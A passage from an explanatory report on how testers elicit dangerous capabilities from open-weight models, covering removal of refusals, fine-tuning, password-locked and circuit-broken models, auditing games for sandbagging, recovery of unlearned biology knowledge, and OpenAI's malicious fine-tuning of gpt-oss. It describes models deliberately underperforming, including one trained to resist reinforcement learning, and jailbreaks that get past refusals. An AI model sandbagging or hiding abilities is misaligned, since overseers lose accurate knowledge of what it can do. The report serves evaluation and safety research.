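Prompts and settings can also lower a score. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers used a mathematics prompt that Z.ai had published. Without it, scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower, apparently only because of how the answers were laid out. CAISI also says that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolding and token budgets. To check that its set-up was not lowering GLM-5.2's scores, CAISI reproduced the results that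 Z.ai had reported on two other benchmarks. This is a useful precaution for any tester, but it can only show that the set-up is as good as the developer's.

Test results also depend on the tools a model is given. Meta gave the models in its hacking tests a command line and Python, and acknowledged that richer tools, such as specialised reverse-engineering software, might have revealed more ability. Black-box testers can correct much of this themselves, without access to the weights, if they know the developer's recommended settings and have time to build good tools.

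The number of attempts matters most when success is possible but uncommon. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack on "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, and on average it reached only step 17. If its true success rate is 10%, testers who stopped after five attempts would have had a 59% chance (0.9^5) of seeing no success. They might then have reported that the model could get about halfway through the attack. Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate, because one success in ten is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any rate from about 0.3% to 45%.

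Short deadlines also limit what testers can find. The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests, build scaffolding for the model or repeat failed runs.

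Outside evaluators can keep testing an open-weight model after its weights are published, but by then nobody can withdraw the weights. A pause between launching the model as a service and publishing its weights would give evaluators more time to test it while the developer can still decide not to publish. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai paused in this way with GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk.

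### Abilities that prompts do not trigger

Even if testers have removed the refusals, switched off the filters, chosen good settings and made many attempts, the model may have an ability that none of their prompts brings out. It may have learned the relevant facts in a form that the test questions do not match, or it may be sandbagging.

Fine-tuning can help because testers can train the model on good examples of the task instead of having to find the right prompt. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of new examples restored harmful abilities that developers had tried to train away. The best evidence of how often prompting misses abilities that fine-tuning reveals comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately hide an ability in a model.

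Access to probabilities also lets testers measure rare answers with fewer queries. If a model gives the correct one-word answer to a question once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who reads only replies would need thousands of them to estimate that rate, while one who can see the probabilities could read it from a single query. Charnock and colleagues list this smaller sampling error as one of the benefits of AL2. The advantage shrinks for long tasks such as a network attack, where success depends on thousands of words and on how the target responds.

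With full access, testers can also alter the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that the success of some attacks on weights or activations correlates with the success of prompt attacks the researchers had set aside. Tampering may therefore help testers anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which would be useful even for a closed model.

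Full access to a model may eventually provide evidence that an ability is absent, which prompting cannot do without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If nothing in the model's activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, the model cannot be tailoring its replies to their politics. A similar finding about a dangerous subject would support an upper bound on the model's ability in that subject. But methods for reading activations are imperfect, and researchers have thoroughly explained models' behavior only on simple tasks.

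Charnock and colleagues write that fine-tuning gives "a more reliable upper-bound on capability estimates". Strictly, a fine-tuned model's score is still a lower bound on capability, though usually a higher and more informative one.

### Reporting both results

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish results with safeguards and without them. Each combination points to a different decision:

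| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found without safeguards | Probably suitable for a hosted service or an open release | May be suitable for release, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found without safeguards | May be suitable for a restricted service, but not for an open release | Not suitable for any release until the safeguards improve |

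Whether a model's weights are safe to publish depends on whether it has dangerous abilities, regardless of how reliably it refuses harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues add that "no dangerous ability found" is itself a lower bound on what the model can do, and they recommend a safety margin.

One illustration uses chemistry questions from WMDP and 39 dangerous requests based on them. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but o1 complied with 10–15% of the dangerous requests and GPT-4o with 50%. Multiplying accuracy by compliance, as in the safety-gap formula, gives 0.07–0.11 for o1 and 0.35–0.38 for GPT-4o. With safeguards on, GPT-4o looks at least three times as dangerous. If somebody published both sets of weights and attackers removed the refusals, the two models would be about equal by this measure.

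Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports in early 2025 and found that developers rarely published results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of Claude but did not report how often it still refused. Meta described some of its hacking tests as running "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests. Independent evaluators mostly tested the versions with safeguards, possibly because they could not get any others.

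A developer might object that one good argument for safety is enough, so a model with no dangerous abilities doesn't need its refusals tested. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal results are still useful for planning, because the same safeguards may later have to protect a more capable model. The objection has some force for an open release, where strong refusals do little to limit what an attacker can do, but it doesn't justify skipping tests of the model without its safeguards.

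Two assessments from 2026 left out fine-tuning. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, so it could have fine-tuned the model, but it chose to test with prompts. It sent the model 30 malicious hacking requests and tried public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. The model refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that had no openly malicious wording.

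CAISI called its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, and noted that anyone who hosts the weights can circumvent the safeguards. It did not test a version with the refusals removed. Refusals probably affected the capability scores more in some subjects than in others. GLM-5.2 did not refuse exploit-writing tasks, so refusals are unlikely to have much lowered its score on ExploitBench, where it captured 21% of the available milestones. In biology, CAISI's safeguard test recorded whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, so it does not set an upper limit on what the model knows.

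Meta was in a stronger position because it had built the model it was assessing, Code World Model, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. Meta concluded that the model adds no serious risk beyond that of existing open models, because it did about as well as three of them, or worse, in hacking, chemistry and biology. Meta said it left malicious fine-tuning out of the assessment because it assumed a malicious user who is not an expert in developing language models. It said it intends to try fine-tuning in future assessments.

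Meta's assumption makes the threat model narrower than it looks, because a person with no training skills can download a version that somebody else has already fine-tuned. The assumption would be more convincing for fine-tuning that needs rare data or a lot of computing power, especially if the few people able to do it had reasons not to share the result.

Meta's argument is about added risk, so errors in the other models' scores also matter. If soft refusals lowered gpt-oss-120b's score, Code World Model looked stronger in comparison than it was, which makes Meta's conclusion more cautious. If they lowered Code World Model's score, the error favoured release. Meta would have had to remove the refusals from all four models to find out which effect was larger.

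### When prompting is enough

The argument for black-box testing is good for a hosted service but doesn't carry over to a downloaded model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats such testing as the minimum for an informative audit, and points out that it carries less risk than deeper access and that its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Users of a hosted service also send prompts, and the filters stay on, but a downloaded model can behave very differently once somebody has changed it.

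Testers who can only send prompts may still learn most of what they need if the developer gives them a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to follow every request, and removes any filters. Developers often make such a version. Using it avoids the two largest problems described here, and testers can deal with the others by using good tools, large token budgets and enough attempts. If the model is closed and customers cannot fine-tune it, these testers have more access than any customer, so black-box testing may be adequate.

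Evaluators of an open-weight model also need to estimate how much further training would add to its capabilities. The developer can help by fine-tuning the model for dangerous tasks and letting outsiders prompt the result, so that they don't need access to the weights. But the outsiders would have to trust that the developer had trained the model competently, or see enough of the data and training records to judge. This is one reason to treat information as a separate form of access.

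Giving testers deeper access creates security risks. Testers who can see a closed model's probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse requests, to plan a real attack. A leak of the testers' notes could show attackers how to get past the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues also acknowledge that a company creates a new security risk if it makes a helpful-only version specially for testing.

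Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce these risks. A developer can let testers run experiments through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, or have them work on its premises under confidentiality agreements. They compare on-site testing to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Such arrangements take staff and time, and researchers have not yet built an interface that is at once flexible, complete and secure.

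Fear of theft is a weak reason for a developer to deny outside testers fine-tuning access to weights it plans to publish within days. The developer would still need to protect its training data and any version it had deliberately made more dangerous. It would also want to keep the option of not publishing, which a leak would take away.

### Side effects of removing refusals

Fine-tuning a model to produce a helpful-only version, which does not refuse requests, can also make its other answers worse. Dombrowski and colleagues had another model rate the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions. After fine-tuning, the ratings were typically 10 to 30 percentage points lower, with smaller losses in larger models. Multiple-choice accuracy did not reveal this damage. Removing refusals by editing the weights directly, without any training, left answer quality almost unchanged.

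Testers can underestimate a model's capabilities if their method of removing refusals damages it. An attacker who used a less damaging method would get a more capable model than the one the testers evaluated.

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines a wider range of side effects in helpful-only versions of Claude and Qwen models. Some versions still refused harmful requests. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so often, and a tester who assumed it no longer refused would have mistaken some refusals for inability. Jinx, a modified version of Qwen3-32B, sometimes recommended dangerous or criminal actions when asked harmless questions. This wouldn't necessarily lower its score on a biology test, but it is a reason to be careful when giving such a model tools and letting it act.

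Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, is the side effect that most complicates a capability test. The researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems, a goal to pursue, and information implying that a high score would interfere with that goal. The helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the ordinary version. The ordinary version often recognized the situation as a test and rejected its premise, while the helpful-only one put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts or less. The test also gave the models a reason to fail, which a normal biology or hacking test would not do.

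The researchers reproduced many of the side effects by training models to comply with harmful requests. Models trained on the same amount of harmless data did not become broadly misaligned, which suggests that the content of the training caused the misalignment, rather than fine-tuning itself. The researchers reduced several of the problems by also training the models on questions about a written description of a consistent helpful-only character. Adding invented documents based on that description made the character even more consistent, but those models sandbagged more.

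In the Llama experiments, leaving refusals on distorts scores far more than removing them does, so these results do not favour testing with refusals on. But testers should check the modified model before relying on its scores. Bowen and colleagues define a model without safeguards as one that refuses nothing and does at least as well as the released version on uncontroversial subjects. Both properties can be measured, and *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for modified models, scores general ability alongside refusals. If the modification has made a model worse at ordinary chemistry, that damage may also explain a low score on dangerous chemistry.

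## Experiments in which the hidden ability is known

Testers cannot normally measure the elicitation gap, because they know *t* but not *a*. Past cases help only a little, because they include only the missed abilities that somebody later drew out, and nobody can count the ones that everyone has missed.

Researchers deliberately hide an ability by training a model that can do a task to do it badly unless the prompt contains a secret signal. They then try to recover the ability without the signal, and compare the resulting score with the score when the signal is present, which shows what the model can really do. For example, if a model scores 20% without the signal, 70% with it, and 60% without it after the researchers' best effort, they have recovered (60 − 20)/(70 − 20), or 80%, of the missing performance.

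### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of experiment. The researchers fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters to answer as well as they could when a prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the hidden ability by further fine-tuning, without using the password.

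The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. When the answers were long, training many times on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. For explaining mistakes in code, a large gap remained however many demonstrations the researchers used. They had produced the strong version of that model with a better training method, and the demonstrations probably weren't good enough to match it.

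Poor demonstrations also limited recovery on other tasks. When the examples came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below their true level. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Biology testers face the same difficulty, since good demonstrations of how to rescue a failing virus culture have to come from a person or model that can do it.

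Demonstrations from one area often unlocked others. Training on one branch of maths restored performance in the others, and this often worked even when each area had its own password, though on MMLU the effect varied by subject. Training on areas that the researchers had never locked did not help much. Testers who suspect that a model is underperforming in virology would therefore want demonstrations from virology, or at least from another area that the same lock covers.

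The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This method requires a way to mark answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the ability in coding and in explaining code. It did much worse in maths because the locked model was imitating one that almost never solved a problem, so training had few correct answers to strengthen. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

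### Harder locks

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods in *The Elicitation Game*. They tested ordinary password-locked models and also built "circuit-broken" ones, whose internal activations are disrupted whenever the password is missing. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning both recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so on code. Activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's activations, worked on neither. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

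In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on both kinds of model from *The Elicitation Game*. They used two versions of Mistral, the base version and the "instruct" version, which has had extra training to follow instructions. The figures give accuracy after each attempt to recover the ability.

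| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
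| The researchers' own method, which trains selected parts of the model | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

On the password-locked models, ordinary fine-tuning did much worse than prompting. Le and colleagues got the opposite result on 11 password-locked models they had built themselves, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap on all of them.

The number of demonstrations may explain some of the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues discuss fine-tuning with as few as four or sixteen demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Results also varied a lot between runs. Full fine-tuning of the locked base model averaged 28% over five runs, give or take 17 points. A tester can repeat the training and keep the best result, but could easily miss the ability by trying only once.

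Fine-tuning works less well on circuit-broken models. When Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken models, none of the methods they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap. The knowledge was still there, since the model scored within four percentage points of the original when given the password. So even a failed attempt at fine-tuning does not prove that an ability is absent.

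Le and colleagues also showed that a multiple-choice score can overstate recovery. Their method, reference-grafting, sets part of the model's internal activity to the level it has when the model answers honestly. It matched fine-tuning on the password-locked models. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, it seemed to recover 89% of the gap when judged only by which letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, as it would have to for an attacker who wants instructions, much of the text was incoherent and genuine recovery was 35%.

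Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) also built a model to resist reinforcement learning. In *Exploration Hacking*, they trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to underperform in a way that left reinforcement learning too few good answers to strengthen. On a coding benchmark, the model passed about 65% of test cases normally and about 20% when the prompt contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning did not close this gap in the strongly locked version of the model.

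Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations closed the gap within about 100 training steps, even though the demonstrations came from a smaller model. The researchers had kept only the good demonstrations, which may be why these worked better than the Llama-7B examples in the earlier study. In biology, ten steps of the same fine-tuning raised accuracy from 80% to 98%. Jang and colleagues call this encouraging but expected, since narrow fine-tuning had produced the locks in the first place. They also found that leading models sometimes reason openly about holding back during training if they know enough about that training, though they may not be able to do it.

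### The auditing games

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which models were underperforming. AISI and its partners tested whether people who didn't know could identify them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless they received a password. A blue team then spent up to 160 person-hours trying to identify the underperforming models without training any of the five, and up to 80 more with permission to train them.

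Without training, the blue team classified one model out of five correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and it named one of the two real sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy. With training, it classified two correctly.

Black-box methods did badly. The team read transcripts of the models' work and tried many prompts, looking for suspicious errors or surprising improvements. Some honest models improved more with new prompts than one of the sandbaggers did. The team also suspected a model that was in effect a copy of the small reference model it had been told it could trust.

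Methods that read the model's activations worked somewhat better. The team used probes, simple classifiers it had trained to recognise dishonesty from those activations. The probes correctly gave high readings for one sandbagger on many tasks, but they did not help with the other, and they raised false alarms on honest models. The team did not trust the probes enough to act on the correct readings.

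Training worked best. After fine-tuning on one correct answer to a question from the test, both sandbaggers performed at least as well as they did with their passwords. The blue team ran out of time to try this on the hacking tasks where the second model was sandbagging, so this result comes from analysis after the game. Practice on different tasks was less reliable, restoring the ability of the model that sandbagged broadly but not of the one that sandbagged only on hacking. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered none of the hidden ability and lowered most scores. A model whose refusals have been removed may therefore still be sandbagging.

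Honest models sometimes improved after training too. One gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, and the team continued to believe it was sandbagging. Almost every model became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the model could win by copying the demonstrated moves.

These false positives are a problem for detecting sandbagging, but they matter less for estimating what an open-weight model can do. If one example adds 10 points to an honest model's score on science questions, the original score underestimated what an attacker could get. Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to train away possible sandbagging than to rely on detecting it.

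The games involved only one blue team and ten models, including those in an earlier practice round. Both sandbaggers in the main game were based on the same Llama model. Taylor and colleagues therefore give no general detection rates, and they warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being deliberately trained to.

### Bringing back "unlearned" knowledge

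Unlearning is further training meant to remove selected knowledge from a finished model. It gives researchers another kind of known ability to test for, because they can measure what the model knew beforehand. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had answered 70% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. They saved eight versions from each method and added one model that another team had published, for a total of 65 models.

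They attacked each model in 11 ways. Five used only prompts. The other six were tampering attacks, which change a model's activations or weights. Two disturbed the activations, one deleted some of the weights, one fine-tuned the model on harmless text, and two fine-tuned it on biology text. The table gives accuracy for the best version from each unlearning method. Guessing would score 25%.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
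|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

A tester with only prompts would have concluded that most of these models knew little biology. Fine-tuning on 128 examples or fewer brought much of the knowledge back within 16 training steps, and for six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. The exception was TAR, which its designers built to resist tampering, but the TAR model struggled to write fluently, so it would have been of little use.

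Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering could help testers anticipate the effects of prompt attacks they have not thought of. The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. AISI staff then tried a prompt attack that they had kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The researchers also used statistical models to predict the result of the worst prompt attack from three other attacks. Including tampering attacks among the three raised predictive accuracy modestly, from 0.77 to 0.82.

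The paper calls the estimate from tampering "conservative", meaning that it errs toward overstating what prompt attacks can do. That mostly held for these unlearned models, but it is only an observed pattern and has exceptions. On the original Llama model, the best prompt attack scored four points higher than the best tampering attack. Prompting also beat fine-tuning on the password-locked models that Niyigaba and colleagues tested. The 65 models are also weaker evidence than 65 independent models would be, because they all descend from one small model and most are snapshots from the same eight training runs.

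An estimate that is cautious about prompt attacks may still be too low for an open-weight release, because attackers can also tamper with the model. The RMU model reached 57% after the strongest of the six tampering attacks, but the original model had scored 70%. If the rest of the knowledge was still in the weights, a more persistent attacker could perhaps have recovered another 13 points.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

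A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because the training may have taught it something new. Che and colleagues fine-tuned on biology text, so some of the recovered accuracy could in principle come from new learning.

Fine-tuning can both elicit existing capabilities and create new ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own. Reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more common if the training keeps the model close to its starting point. The score after training does not show which happened, so researchers have developed several controls.

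One way to tell whether training revealed a skill or taught it is to use very little data. A single solved programming problem cannot teach a model to solve hundreds of others, so Greenblatt and colleagues' models must already have had most of that skill. This argument is weaker when the test is repetitive, as the tic-tac-toe result shows.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a stricter control. They took models that had undergone unlearning, trained them on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, and tested them on others. They chose facts that could not be inferred from one another. For example, learning the years of some twentieth-century events should not help a model work out the year of an unrelated one. Each run used 628 questions for training and a separate 157 for testing. If the model answered the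 test questions correctly, it must have kept those facts through unlearning.

They gave the original model the same training and divided the unlearned model's accuracy by the original's. For facts from the models' original training, this ratio was at least 88% for every unlearning method that left the rest of the model's performance largely intact. Lucky guesses inflate the ratio somewhat. If the original scored 70% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score 25%, for a ratio of 36%. But a ratio of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 62%, which guessing alone cannot explain.

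Training on unrelated material is another control, because unrelated text could not have taught the missing biology. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that such training almost completely restored what two unlearning methods had suppressed. In some cases, rephrasing a question or putting five examples in the prompt raised accuracy more than tenfold.

Researchers can also give the same training to a model that isn't hiding anything. In the auditing games, the trusted reference model gained 10 points on one group of reasoning tasks after seeing a single example. The sandbagger that underperformed on hacking gained about 35 points there, though the password raised its score by only 13. So something other than the removal of sandbagging probably caused part of its improvement.

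The speed of learning may help too. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learned to match medical terms with their official code numbers, and it learned a pair faster if it already had some hidden knowledge of it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a more formal measure, the number of bits of useful information that training stores in the weights. Teaching a new ability should take more bits than unlocking an old one. The paper develops the idea with simplified models, so testers would need to see it work on large ones before relying on it.

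For open weights, whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it matters less than it may seem, because *a*(*B*) includes gains from both. An attacker who can afford the training needed to get a working exploit has no reason to care which one happened.

The distinction between revealing an ability and teaching one still helps to estimate how much effort an attacker would need. Revealing an ability can take a few examples, sometimes harmless ones, and very little computing. Teaching one may require a large set of expert demonstrations, which many attackers could not write and might not recognise as correct. Developers therefore filter dangerous material out of the original training data in the hope of leaving nothing to reveal. This protection lasts until somebody publishes the missing data or a model that has already learned from it. The distinction matters more for a hosted model that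 customers cannot fine-tune, because they can reach only the abilities already in its weights.

Testers who teach a model new skills may overstate what attackers with fewer resources could achieve. The developer may then hold back a model that would have been safe to release, at least with respect to attackers who lack the testers' data.

### Planted and natural abilities

A password lock is a simple rule, and a model may fail to show a natural ability for more complicated reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that they trained the strong versions of most of their models specifically for the task, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. They tested part of this concern on very small models locked from the start of training. These took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked later, though the total was still small.

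Planted knowledge can also be harder to recover than natural knowledge. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays for made-up people. Unlearning seemed to remove these facts more thoroughly than facts from the original training. A tester who tries a recovery method on planted facts could therefore underestimate or overestimate it, depending on how the researchers planted and hid the ability.

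A method that recovers an ability hidden in one way may not recover an ability hidden in another. Le and colleagues found an internal adjustment that restored performance in models prompted to answer wrongly. The same adjustment recovered almost nothing in models fine-tuned to underperform. They leave open whether their method would work on sandbagging that no one deliberately induced.

The unlearning experiments are closer to a real release than the password experiments, because their models learned the knowledge in ordinary training and the researchers suppressed it with methods a developer might use. They are therefore the better guide to what happens when somebody downloads a model with "removed" knowledge. But they mostly test recall of facts, in fairly small models. None of the experiments hides the ability to carry out a task as long as a full network attack.

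Most of the successful recoveries also depended on good demonstrations. People may be unable to supply these for a task that a model does better than any human expert, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning could be unreliable in such cases. Their experiments cover only abilities that some prompt could bring out, and do not measure what a model gains from better tools and scaffolding.

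Testers can reduce some of these doubts by hiding a known ability in a copy of the model they are about to assess. They could password-lock the copy on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, then ask colleagues who don't know the password to recover the ability with the same time and budget as the real evaluation. If the colleagues fail, a low score from the same procedure on the real test deserves little trust. If they succeed, the procedure can defeat at least that lock on that model.

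## Malicious fine-tuning: OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

A developer that tests a real model before release has no password to check its result against. The most detailed published test of this kind comes from Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and three colleagues at OpenAI, who attacked gpt-oss-120b before the company released its weights in August 2025. They used a method they called malicious fine-tuning, training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking to imitate what an attacker might do with a downloaded copy.

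Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google and Meta, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

OpenAI instead asked whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to "High" capability, a level in its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to manage severe risks. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds a second question, whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. The framework also covers AI that speeds up AI research, but the researchers left this out because gpt-oss was far from High in that area and they doubted a little more training would change that.

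### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The threat model assumes a technically skilled attacker who has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data, and can spend perhaps seven figures in dollars on computing. This attacker can train gpt-oss a good deal further but cannot build a comparable model from scratch.

Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, according to OpenAI's model card. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, a seven-figure sum like the attacker's assumed budget. It excludes failed experiments, data and salaries, so the real cost of development would be much higher. Still, the claim that this attacker could not train a rival model depends at least as much on the attacker lacking expertise as on lacking money.

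OpenAI had advantages that few attackers share. It used the same reinforcement learning system that it uses to train its own reasoning models, and unpublished data it had built with specialists. OpenAI notes that assembling some of the biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. So the testers may well have outdone an amateur or a small criminal group, as a conditional bound requires. The test is a weaker guide to what a government laboratory with its own biologists could do.

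### Ending refusals

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, using reinforcement learning to reward answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0% with only mild adjustment of the training settings, and the model kept its ability on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Multiple-choice tests can miss damage from fine-tuning, as they did with the Llama models. But gpt-oss later did well on long written answers about biology too, so any damage was probably small.

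How much this step adds depends on how often the released model refuses. gpt-oss refused all of OpenAI's long-form questions about biological threats and scored zero. On *BioTIER* (2026), a later test of how reliably models refuse hazardous biology requests, it scored 47.1%, the best result of any open-weight model. gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks in OpenAI's study.

### Training for biology

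For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while it reasoned, because OpenAI had previously found that browsing raised scores on biological risk tests. The training data included public and unpublished biology questions, as well as tasks from Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for long web searches. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the written steps of an experiment. The researchers therefore used o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time, to insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them.

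They measured the result on four tests:

- **Tacit knowledge:** multiple-choice questions about things people normally learn from colleagues or from doing the work. OpenAI wrote these with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work.
- **Long-form questions:** written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. Another model marked them against detailed answer keys.
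- **ProtocolQA:** short answers that identify what went wrong in a published protocol.
- **TroubleshootingBench:** a similar test that uses 52 protocols from scientists' own laboratory work, which are not available online.

The table gives OpenAI's scores as percentages. OpenAI tested the three rival open-weight models without a browser or extra training, but used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get around the models' refusals.

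| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| The same, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with browsing and biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
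| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Expert baseline | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Most of the improvement came from ending refusals and adding the browser. Beyond those two changes, the specialist biology training added 0.3 to 4.6 points. On ProtocolQA, the test the planted-error data was meant to help with, the whole process raised the original model's score by less than two points.

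Fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on tacit knowledge and the long-form questions. It was 11 points behind on ProtocolQA and more than six behind on TroubleshootingBench. On tacit knowledge, OpenAI puts fine-tuned gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 in the text of the paper but behind o3 in the model card, which matches the scores above. A one-point difference either way has little effect on the conclusion.

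The comparison with experts varies by test because OpenAI calculated the baselines in different ways. On tacit knowledge, the 80% baseline is the score of the experts' most common answers. A single expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model in the table beat that. On ProtocolQA, the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates was 42%, and no model reached it. On the long-form questions, all the models that answered scored more than three times the approximate expert baseline, which may mean that models can easily write thorough answers that match a marking scheme.

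SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. OpenAI reports that, on average, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored similarly to o3 and about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. To test DeepSeek with browsing, the researchers used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product that appeared to run on R1.

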